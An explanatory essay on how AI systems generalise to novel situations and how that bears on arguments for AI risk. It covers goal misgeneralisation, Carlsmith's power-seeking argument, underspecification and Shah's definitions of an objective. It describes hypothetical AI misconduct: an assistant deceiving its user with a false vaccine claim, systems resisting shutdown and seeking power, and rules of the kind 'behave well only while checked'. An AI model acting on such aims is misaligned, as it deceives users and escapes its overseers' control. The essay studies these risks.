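# Predicting how AI systems generalise, and what uncertainty about it does to arguments for AI risk

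## What generalisation is and where risk arguments depend on it

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training. Developers create a modern AI system by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The training procedure repeatedly gives the network examples, scores its outputs and adjusts the values slightly to improve the score. The system's usefulness depends on generalisation because users' requests are almost never copies of the training examples. Much of the worry about advanced AI also depends on generalisation, because training scores the network only on the training examples, and several different rules may earn the same score on them.

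The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from, together with how often each occurs. A shop assistant who learns the job on quiet weekday mornings has something like a training distribution too, made up of regular customers and small purchases, with the manager watching from the next till. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) define a distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions in training and in testing. If the assistant then works alone on the Saturday before Christmas, some things change in proportion (more customers, more returns) and others are new in kind (nobody is watching).

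*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange social events for Alice, who usually meets her friends over dinner. The training examples fit both the rule "book whatever Alice prefers" and the rule "book a restaurant". When the pandemic comes and Alice asks for video calls, an assistant that follows the restaurant rule keeps reserving tables, and in the imagined dialogue it also overcomes her objection with a false statement about vaccines. The absence of a pandemic never varied during training, and Shah and colleagues point out that any training run has a great many such "fixed" features. Their other examples include the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

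A situation is novel, in the sense that matters here, when it lies far enough from training that resemblance to past examples no longer determines what the system will do. An unfamiliar input isn't always novel in this sense. A language model constantly receives English sentences that nobody has written before, and it handles them because they resemble millions of others. Novelty comes in degrees, and arguments about catastrophe concern the most novel situations, where a system has a real opportunity to take control of something important. Developers can hardly stage such an opportunity for practice.

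### Competence, tendency and power

Three questions about the shop assistant on his Saturday are worth keeping separate, because a good answer to one is no guide to the others. Can he still work the till with thirty people in the queue? What does he do with a banknote that a customer drops? Does he hold the key to the safe?

The usual terms for AI systems are capability, meaning what a system can do, and propensity, meaning what it tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). For example, some systems tend to answer questions whether or not they have the information, a trait called ultracrepidarianism. On tests where the accompanying passage leaves half the questions unanswerable, this trait lowers a system's score however well it reads. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities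 differed predictably in performance when their propensities differed.

Capability is hard to define for a neural network. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training from scratch. On this definition, a system can have a capability that it never displays unprompted, so watching what it does may not reveal everything it could do.

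Power is also separate, because it depends on what people connect the system to and who can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses much the same division in its chapter on loss of control. It argues that to escape human control, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. It attributes the disagreement among experts to all three.

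The phrase "generalisation behaviour" refers here to the middle question: which propensities a system shows in novel situations, given how its developers trained it.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that competence can carry over to a new situation while the intended goal does not. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, varied enough that the agent could not succeed by memorising sequences of moves. But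 the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

For the test, the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ran past it. It cleared the obstacles as competently as before and continued to the end of the level, where there was no longer a coin.

To narrow down what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that an agent heading for the wall should stop there and one simply heading right should go through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the component of the same agent that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. One training run had thus produced two different stand-ins for the coin.

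An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the result needs careful interpretation. Armstrong and colleagues measured this when they repeated the experiment for a company that was promoting its own remedy. Their agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a crude policy that only moves and jumps rightwards. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent being better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

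This is called goal misgeneralisation. Write $R$ for the reward the designers intended (get the coin) and $R'$ for a substitute (get to the right-hand end). On the training levels, the best way to earn one is also the best way to earn the other. On the test levels, the best way to earn each is different, and the agent behaves as if it were maximising $R'$. This happened even though the designers rewarded the right thing, which was getting the coin. In goal misspecification, by contrast, developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a misspecified goal, in which human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers any better.

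Goal misgeneralisation also differs from plain breakdown because the system stays competent and can do sustained harm, whereas a system that breaks down usually achieves nothing. A DeepMind experiment by Shah and colleagues showed both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

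To formally distinguish wrong goals from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how well a path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a mechanism following fixed responses. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for an incoherent path. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. A less computationally demanding check is to score the agent on the suspected substitute goal as well as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this check in similar games.

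CoinRun supports only limited conclusions about goal misgeneralisation. The agent was a small network that may never have recognised the coin as a possible goal. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin. A system that knows what its users want and does something else would be a different case. The failure was also easy to reduce, since the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. That remedy depends on someone thinking to vary the coin's position, though, and outside the game there are too many fixed features to list. CoinRun also does not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues note that they built many of their own examples to display it, and that the concept of goal misgeneralisation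 cannot be used to predict which goal a given training run will produce.

### The misalignment argument

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims or tendencies that its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, stresses that misaligned behaviour is still competent. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was pursuing the right objective badly. Carlsmith compares misalignment to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target, and contrasts it with a nuclear plant melting down.

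The misalignment argument is the argument that powerful AI systems are likely to act on unintended aims with catastrophic results. Carlsmith's version has six premises, including one about the incentives to build such systems. A shorter version with five is enough to show where generalisation comes in:

1. Developers will build and deploy AI systems powerful enough to threaten human control. *(Capability)*
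2. These systems will pursue aims, planning towards outcomes across many kinds of situation. *(Partly capability, partly generalisation)*
3. In novel situations, those aims will differ from the intended ones. *(Generalisation)*
4. The unintended aims will lead the systems to seek power over people. *(Mostly generalisation)*
5. People will not correct the systems in time. *(Capability, and how institutions respond)*

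Premise 1 is about what systems can do. Carlsmith means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that can plan using a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining power.

Planning is also a capability, so that part of premise 2 belongs with premise 1. The rest of premise 2 is a claim about generalisation, that the system will plan towards a steady aim from one situation to the next. Under the definition Shah and colleagues use, a system has an aim if an observer can describe its behaviour as doing a certain task well, whether or not the network represents that task. But an aim defined this way applies only to the setting in which the behaviour was observed. For example, "gets coins" was a fair description of the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training, but it stopped being one when the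 coin was moved.

Premise 3 is CoinRun on a larger scale, and it is the purest generalisation claim in the list.

Premise 4 relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, something worth having because it helps with other goals, as money does. Carlsmith, following earlier writers, lists five for AI systems: staying in operation, keeping their present objectives, improving their own cognitive abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. The thought is that systems with very different final goals will converge on these five because they would help with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives a modest example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, where AI players learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding.

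The weak point in the misalignment argument is the step from saying that power would be useful to AI systems to saying that they will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but says he would still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument depends on an even stronger claim, that systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but thinks it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they bring. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents the misalignment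 argument is about.

Carlsmith allows that a system could be misaligned without seeking power. His example is a grid controller that wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms but never considers plans for gaining control of anything. Training might favour such systems, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. He doubts that such a system would be easy to get, because it would have to keep passing over a useful kind of plan that it can recognise. The dispute is about which habits a system keeps outside training, so premise 4 is mostly a claim about generalisation.

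Premise 5 depends on how the systems' abilities compare with those of their overseers, and on how quickly the overseers notice and act. Unlike spilled radioactive material, a capable system that seeks power would resist efforts to contain it.

Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that all six of his premises come true by 2070, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He calls the estimate highly unstable.

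### The high-stakes claim and three positions

The high-stakes claim, which often accompanies the misalignment argument but needs much less support, is that advanced AI will have enough influence for its behaviour to matter enormously, whichever way it generalises. Speaking to Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested imagining 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with their thinking and their computers sped up a thousandfold, and asking what they would achieve in the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years. Anything involving the outside world would go more slowly, but something like the progress made between the sixteenth century and the present might still fit into years or decades. Ngo expects extreme outcomes to dominate the overall effect, and he includes an end to scarcity among them as well as catastrophe. The high-stakes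 claim depends on premise 1 and on people using the systems widely, so doubts about premises 3 and 4 do not undermine it.

Those doubts divide the three main positions on generalisation. The first is that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to predict how advanced ones will behave in novel situations, so confident forecasts of disaster and of safety are both unfounded. The second is that capabilities will carry over to novel situations but alignment predictably will not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could threaten human existence, holds this view. The third is that good behaviour will carry over as well, for instance because, as Thorstad argues, systems have less room to misgeneralise as they become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

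## Why training data do not settle behaviour in new situations

All three positions are about what a trained system does in situations its training examples don't cover. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying difficulty in 1955 and called it the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, and people take this as evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets the date at 1 January 2030. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so the same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two statements predict different colours after that date.

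Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts with. Someone brought up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030, green from then on) would find those words basic, and would have to explain "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen from then on". Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that past cases support extending them to new ones. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our practices, possibly through historical accident. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that this is a different problem from David Hume's older doubt about whether past regularities justify any prediction at all. Even someone who accepts that they do still has to choose which regularity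 to extend.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an AI version of the riddle. They define "saferous" as "safe while a certain condition holds, dangerous otherwise", where the condition can be any that holds throughout training and stops holding once the system is in use. Developers who train a system on safe responses have also trained it on saferous ones, because the examples are identical. In CoinRun, the condition was that the coin sat at the right-hand end of the level. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, work by making such a condition false.

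### Counting the rules that fit

The no-free-lunch theorem gives a mathematical version of the riddle. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the training data give the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. In the version that Ebtekar and colleagues use, exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the training data perfectly. At any input outside the data, these rules split evenly, with $k^{n-m-1}$ of them giving each possible output. The proof is by counting, because a rule can give any output on an input outside the data.

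Here is a small case. An AI system pays a company's invoices, and three yes-or-no facts describe each invoice: whether the sum is large, whether a person checks the payment, and whether the supplier is foreign. That makes 8 possible inputs. The system either pays the supplier or diverts the money elsewhere. Training covers 6 of the inputs, and the correct output is "pay the supplier" in all of them. The two missing inputs are the large, unchecked payments, one to a domestic supplier and one to a foreign supplier. With two outputs and two unlabelled inputs, $2^{8-6} = 4$ rules fit the data perfectly:

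| Rule | Six training cases | Large, unchecked, domestic | Large, unchecked, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays | pays | pays |
| B | pays | diverts | pays |
| C | pays | pays | diverts |
| D | pays | diverts | diverts |

All four rules score 100% in training. On each missing input, two of them pay the supplier and two divert the money. If the four were equally likely, any forecast about a large unchecked payment would be right half the time, and further analysis of the six training cases would not improve it. Many more rules can fit when there are more missing inputs. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million possible inputs, and if training covers all but 100 of them, roughly $10^{30}$ rules still fit.

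A learner that does better than chance on the missing inputs must therefore prefer some rules that fit the data over others, for a reason that is not in the data. This preference is its inductive bias, which can come from the network's structure, training procedure or initial parameter values. Experience with earlier problems can't be the ultimate source of this bias, because learning from old problems which rules tend to hold in new ones is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and dies when it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation is spread evenly over all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days of testing do no better than chance on the fourth.

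Prediction is still possible. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, and almost all of them are patternless lists of outputs. The actual world has a great deal of structure, and animals and machines do learn from it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even in the chemistry where life began, functions that a simple circuit can compute would have turned up more often than others, so evolution never started with all functions equally likely. The theorem does show that a forecast about unlabelled cases can only be as good as the forecaster's assumptions about bias. It also shows why counting rules is a poor way to get probabilities. Three of the four rules in the table lead to theft in some situation, but that doesn't make theft 75% likely, which matters for the "counting arguments" some people offer for misalignment.

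### What a good test score guarantees

Developers usually check a trained system on a held-out test set, a random sample of the available examples that they keep out of training. With $n$ test examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is about 1.2 percentage points. So if a system gets 5% of the test wrong, its developers can be fairly confident that it will get no more than about 6.2% of further examples wrong, provided those examples come from the same distribution.

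*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this guarantee as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. An average barely constrains behaviour in rare situations. If a system always fails in a situation that comes up once in a million examples, those failures add 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate, and a test of 10,000 examples has only about a 1% chance of including one. Failures in situations that never come up in the training distribution add nothing to that error rate, so the guarantee does not cover them.

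Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that a perfect score can leave a language model's behaviour in new situations undetermined. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it completed them so that the numbers still matched. The model did this 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did.

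They also trained versions with extra data designed to encourage or discourage this behaviour. All the versions reached the same minimal loss on the ordinary test, but they differed widely on the strange openings. The ordinary training objective did not reward matching the numbers after a broken opening, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. The result is encouraging in one way, because the model often extended a sensible rule without being trained to, but nobody could have predicted the figure from the test score.

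### The domain-adaptation bound

There is also theory for the case where the data in use differ from the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of current users (the source) and then handed to a new user (the target). Leaving out a correction for sample size, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

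Here $h$ is the trained filter, $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the new user's email, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on email like that in training. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the learner could have ended up with. The term $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how far apart the source and target input distributions, $D_S$ and $D_T$, are by comparing how often pairs of rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on each. It is twice the largest gap between these two disagreement rates over all pairs, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves, so it is large when no single rule does well on both.

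Some invented figures show how the bound behaves:

| New user | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the old ones | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Rather different | 2% | 40% | 3% | 45% |
| Very different | 2% | 95% | 5% | 102% |

The bound is useful for the first user. For the second, it is only slightly below the 50% error rate of a coin toss, and for the third it rules nothing out, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

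The invoice system is an extreme case. Rules A and D agree on every training input and disagree on every large unchecked payment, so if those payments are the target, half the divergence is 1. The other two terms are zero, because the trained rule made no mistakes in training and rule A is right everywhere. The bound therefore allows any target error from 0 to 100%. It doesn't predict failure, because it would be the same if the system learned rule A and never made a mistake.

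In practice the bound is weaker still, because the divergence has to be estimated from samples. This adds $4\sqrt{(2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta))/m'}$, where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how flexible its rules are. With a modest VC dimension of 100, 100,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone is about 0.63. The method also needs a sample of target inputs. A company that makes spam filters can collect a new user's email, but AI developers have no sample of real opportunities for a system to seize control.

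### Identical training, different behaviour

Real networks may still generalise consistently even if the bound is uninformative. Researchers can test this by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. If the data and the learning method together determined behaviour in new situations, the copies should behave alike there.

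In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For instance, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him." All the copies started with the same values from BERT and differed only in the initial values of a small component added on top and in the order of the training examples.

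On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then used sentences built to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a system using that shortcut will answer that it does. On sentences like these, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

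The copies varied more on some kinds of sentence than on others. Every copy scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers"). Five of the test's six broad categories gave fairly consistent results. So someone who had examined a few copies could have predicted that the rest would fail on passives, but not how any particular copy would handle a swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many equally good solutions were available in training, and that small accidents determined which one each copy reached.

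D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, and they looked for this problem across many applications. They distinguish it from cases where the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, because the marks helped it score well in training. Retraining such a system should reproduce the fault. In an underspecified case, a good rule scores as well as a bad one, so which one training returns depends partly on luck.

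Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with one parameter $\beta$ for how fast the disease spreads and another, $D$, for how many days people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and only this rate can be estimated from early data. If the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both fit perfectly. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ from which they started the fitting.

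They then tested image classifiers, training 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuning 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a shared starting point. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary images and on altered or unusual ones, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
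| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some alterations, the copies' scores varied at least ten times as much as on ordinary images, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on altered ones. But the differences between copies were small compared with the overall drop in accuracy. All the ResNet-50 copies did badly on pixelated images, which a developer could have learned by testing one of them. The larger model also did better in every row. D'Amour and colleagues note that more data and larger models had generally improved results on such tests, and that these results rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. Later researchers studied this pattern under the name "accuracy on the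 line".

Most of these results concern capability, but one is more relevant to propensity. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured how strongly each system's associations between gender and profession correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although all the systems were about equally good at rating similarity. An unintended tendency can therefore vary a good deal between systems that score about the same on the developers' own test.

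### What later work has changed

Later work supports the central finding, with some qualifications. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, reports that Juneja and colleagues found a divide among McCoy's 100 copies. Those that used grammar and those that relied on shared words occupy separate "basins", regions of good solutions with worse ones in between. This suggests that the copies had learned two distinct strategies, rather than one strategy carried out with varying skill.

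Some apparent differences between seeds are noise, because a finite test set favours one copy over another by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller size, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated real variation between copies was 0.21 points. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. This noise can't explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it is a reason to be careful with small gaps.

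The effect has also appeared in much newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion adjustable values on 460 hours of recorded reading. They did this six times, with a different random seed each time. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of voices, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the new ones. A model four times larger showed the same pattern with a smaller spread of 2.66 points, though from only three seeds.

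When Ginjala and colleagues trained on 960 hours of more varied speech, the choice of random seed mattered much less, but it still mattered for some groups of speakers. But going from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean recordings made models trained with different seeds vary more in how unequally they performed across groups.

Larger models may be more consistent across training runs in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions first converged, then diverged. Those of the larger models then slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but those of the smaller models never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so size helped least where data were scarce. It is hard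 to say how much the largest current models would differ if their developers retrained them, partly because few people can afford to test this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, because of the cost.

### Simplicity bias and its limits

Something beyond the data decides how networks generalise, and the most popular view is that it favours simplicity. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this preference explains much of what once seemed puzzling about neural networks. They often have more adjustable values than training examples and can memorise random labels, so older theory suggested that they should do badly on new data. Wilson replies that a learner can safely choose from a huge range of rules if it has what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference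 for some rules that doesn't exclude the others.

He illustrates this by fitting curves to points. A polynomial with many terms can fit almost any set of points. Suppose the learning procedure penalises every term, and penalises higher powers of $x$ more. If the points lie on a straight line, it will choose that line, even though countless more complicated curves fit equally well. It can still use the higher powers if the points follow a complicated curve. On this view, neural networks have a similar bias towards simple functions, even without an explicit penalty.

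Wilson puts the argument in mathematical form as a limit on how much worse a rule can do on new data than it did in training. Except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases,

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

$R(h)$ is the expected error of rule $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on the $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ is the range of possible errors. $P(h)$ is a weight given to the rule before anyone looks at the data, with simpler rules getting more weight. One way to set the weight is by how far the trained network can be compressed. If it compresses to a million bits, the expected error with 100 million training examples exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. With only a million examples, that limit rises to about 59 points, which is nearly useless. Researchers have obtained informative bounds of this type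 even for networks with billions of adjustable values.

This helps explain why networks do well on ordinary new examples. It doesn't extend to novel situations, because $R(h)$ is an average over data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If large unchecked payments never occur in that distribution, rules A and D have the same $R(h)$, and the bound holds for both.

Simplicity bias can still support some predictions about new situations, if we assume that the preference for simple rules also shapes behaviour there. It counts against rules with arbitrary exceptions. For example, the CoinRun agent is unlikely to have learned to chase the coin on every level except those with exactly seven obstacles. In the invoice case, simplicity favours rule A, which has no exceptions, and gives some reason to doubt rules B and C, which arbitrarily treat domestic and foreign suppliers differently.

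Knowing that a network tends to learn simple rules is much less useful when several of the candidate rules are simple. "Get the coin" and "go right" are both short descriptions, and "go right" may be simpler for a network because it doesn't require recognising a coin. "Check whether the words match" and "check who did what to whom" are also both simple, and McCoy's copies of BERT divided between them despite having the same network structure and training method. A developer can't infer from a general tendency towards simplicity which simple rule a network will learn, or whether the intended one is the simplest.

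Goodman's point about language makes this harder. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which numbers run from 0 to 18 and arithmetic wraps around after 18, like hours on a clock. In the data, 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people will guess the rule $f(x) = x$. But $f(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ also fits all three points, and it maps 0 to 9. One can invent a notation in which this second rule is shorter, even though the first seems obviously simpler. Any preference among rules can be described as a preference for short descriptions in some language, so the claim that networks favour simplicity is incomplete until someone specifies the language.

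For a network that has already had a lot of training, the language presumably depends on what it has learned. A language model that has read millions of documents about audits and inspections probably already has a concept of being checked. "Behave well when someone is checking" could then be a short rule for it, though it would be a very complicated one for a network that had to learn the concept from scratch. So a rule of the saferous type isn't always contrived for the network. The model still might not adopt the rule, because "behave well" is even shorter.

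Ebtekar and colleagues try to answer which language to use. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out. Their version measures length relative to all the information already available to the predictor, so a program that uses existing knowledge counts as short. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this ideal only if its code contains extra information about the data to be predicted. They also cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate the ideal.

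The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would do much better, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not ensure accurate predictions. It applies to predictors that can spread probability over several outcomes, but fails for a predictor that must commit to a single answer each time, which is closer to the position of a system that has to act. The paper leaves behaviour outside the training distribution, including the saferous problem, mostly to future work.

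One suggested use of an ideal predictor is to check whether a better learning algorithm could fix a mistake. For example, image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background, because water birds and water appeared together in the training photographs. If the ideal predictor would avoid this mistake given the same photographs, a better algorithm might fix it. If it would make the same mistake, the algorithm is not at fault, and developers need to work out what extra information leads people to the right answer and find a way to supply it.

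## The view that nobody can yet predict how future systems will generalise

Many arguments about AI risk predict a system's behaviour from its goals, which avoids the problem of choosing between rules that fit the same data. Someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict a good deal about its next move, even in a new position. Risk arguments apply the same method to much stranger situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes a common version of the argument: very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so a system whose goals are even slightly wrong will end up working against people.

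In a later essay, *Definitions of "objective" should be Probable and Predictive* (2023), Shah questions whether the word "objective" can support a conclusion like that. He applies two tests to definitions of the word. A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that future deep-learning systems will have objectives in that sense. It is *predictive* if someone who knows that a system has such an objective, and how it behaved in training, can predict important parts of its behaviour in novel situations, such as whether it would turn on its users once it was able to succeed. Shah argues that every definition he knows of fails at least one of these tests.

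Confident optimists, as much as confident pessimists, rely on predictions about how AI systems will generalise to extremely novel situations. Pessimists expect a system with an unintended objective to seek power. Optimists expect that rewarding helpfulness will produce a system whose objective is to help, and that it will go on helping when it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

### Six definitions of an objective

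Shah divides the definitions into structural and behavioural ones. A structural definition identifies an object in the training process or the network and treats it as the cause of the system's behaviour. A behavioural definition works backwards from what the system does. Economists do this when they use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to construct a utility function from a person's preferences among gambles. If those preferences are consistent enough, the person acts as if they were maximising that function.

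| Definition | What counts as the objective | Probable? | Predictive? | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer structural | The reward function, or whatever else scored the system in training | Yes | No | Systems often stop pursuing the reward in new situations |
| Inner structural, strict | The metric that a giant circuit in the network uses to evaluate outcomes | No | Yes | No strong argument that training produces such a circuit |
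| Inner structural, loose | Some goal towards which the network does something like optimisation | Yes | No | Too vague to settle what happens in new situations |
| Behavioural everywhere, any function | A function that the system's behaviour maximises in all possible situations | Yes | No | Any behaviour at all maximises some function |
| Behavioural everywhere, simple functions only | The same, but the function must be simple, such as the number of paperclips | No | Yes | No strong argument that systems will have one |
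| Behavioural in training | A function that the system's behaviour maximises in training | Yes | No | Many functions fit, and they disagree elsewhere |

The outer structural definition is easy to satisfy, since every trained system has something that scored it. But current systems mostly break when they are far from their training, and a few competently pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Shah leaves open whether future systems will pursue their training reward. CoinRun also shows a deeper problem with the outer definition. Suppose the designers had given the 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of for reaching the coin. The coin was always at that end in training, so the scores would have been the same, and so would the resulting agent. Under the outer definition, the same agent would have a different objective depending on which scoring rule the designers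 wrote.

The inner definitions describe how the network works. Under the strict definition, the network contains a circuit that evaluates outcomes by some metric, and the system acts on those evaluations. An observer who knew this could predict a lot, for example that a capable system would try to avoid being switched off if shutdown would lower the score. The loose definition requires only that the network do something like optimisation towards some goal. This is much easier to believe of future systems, but it leaves open when the optimisation happens and what else influences the system. Shah allows that an intermediate definition might pass both tests, but he does not know of one.

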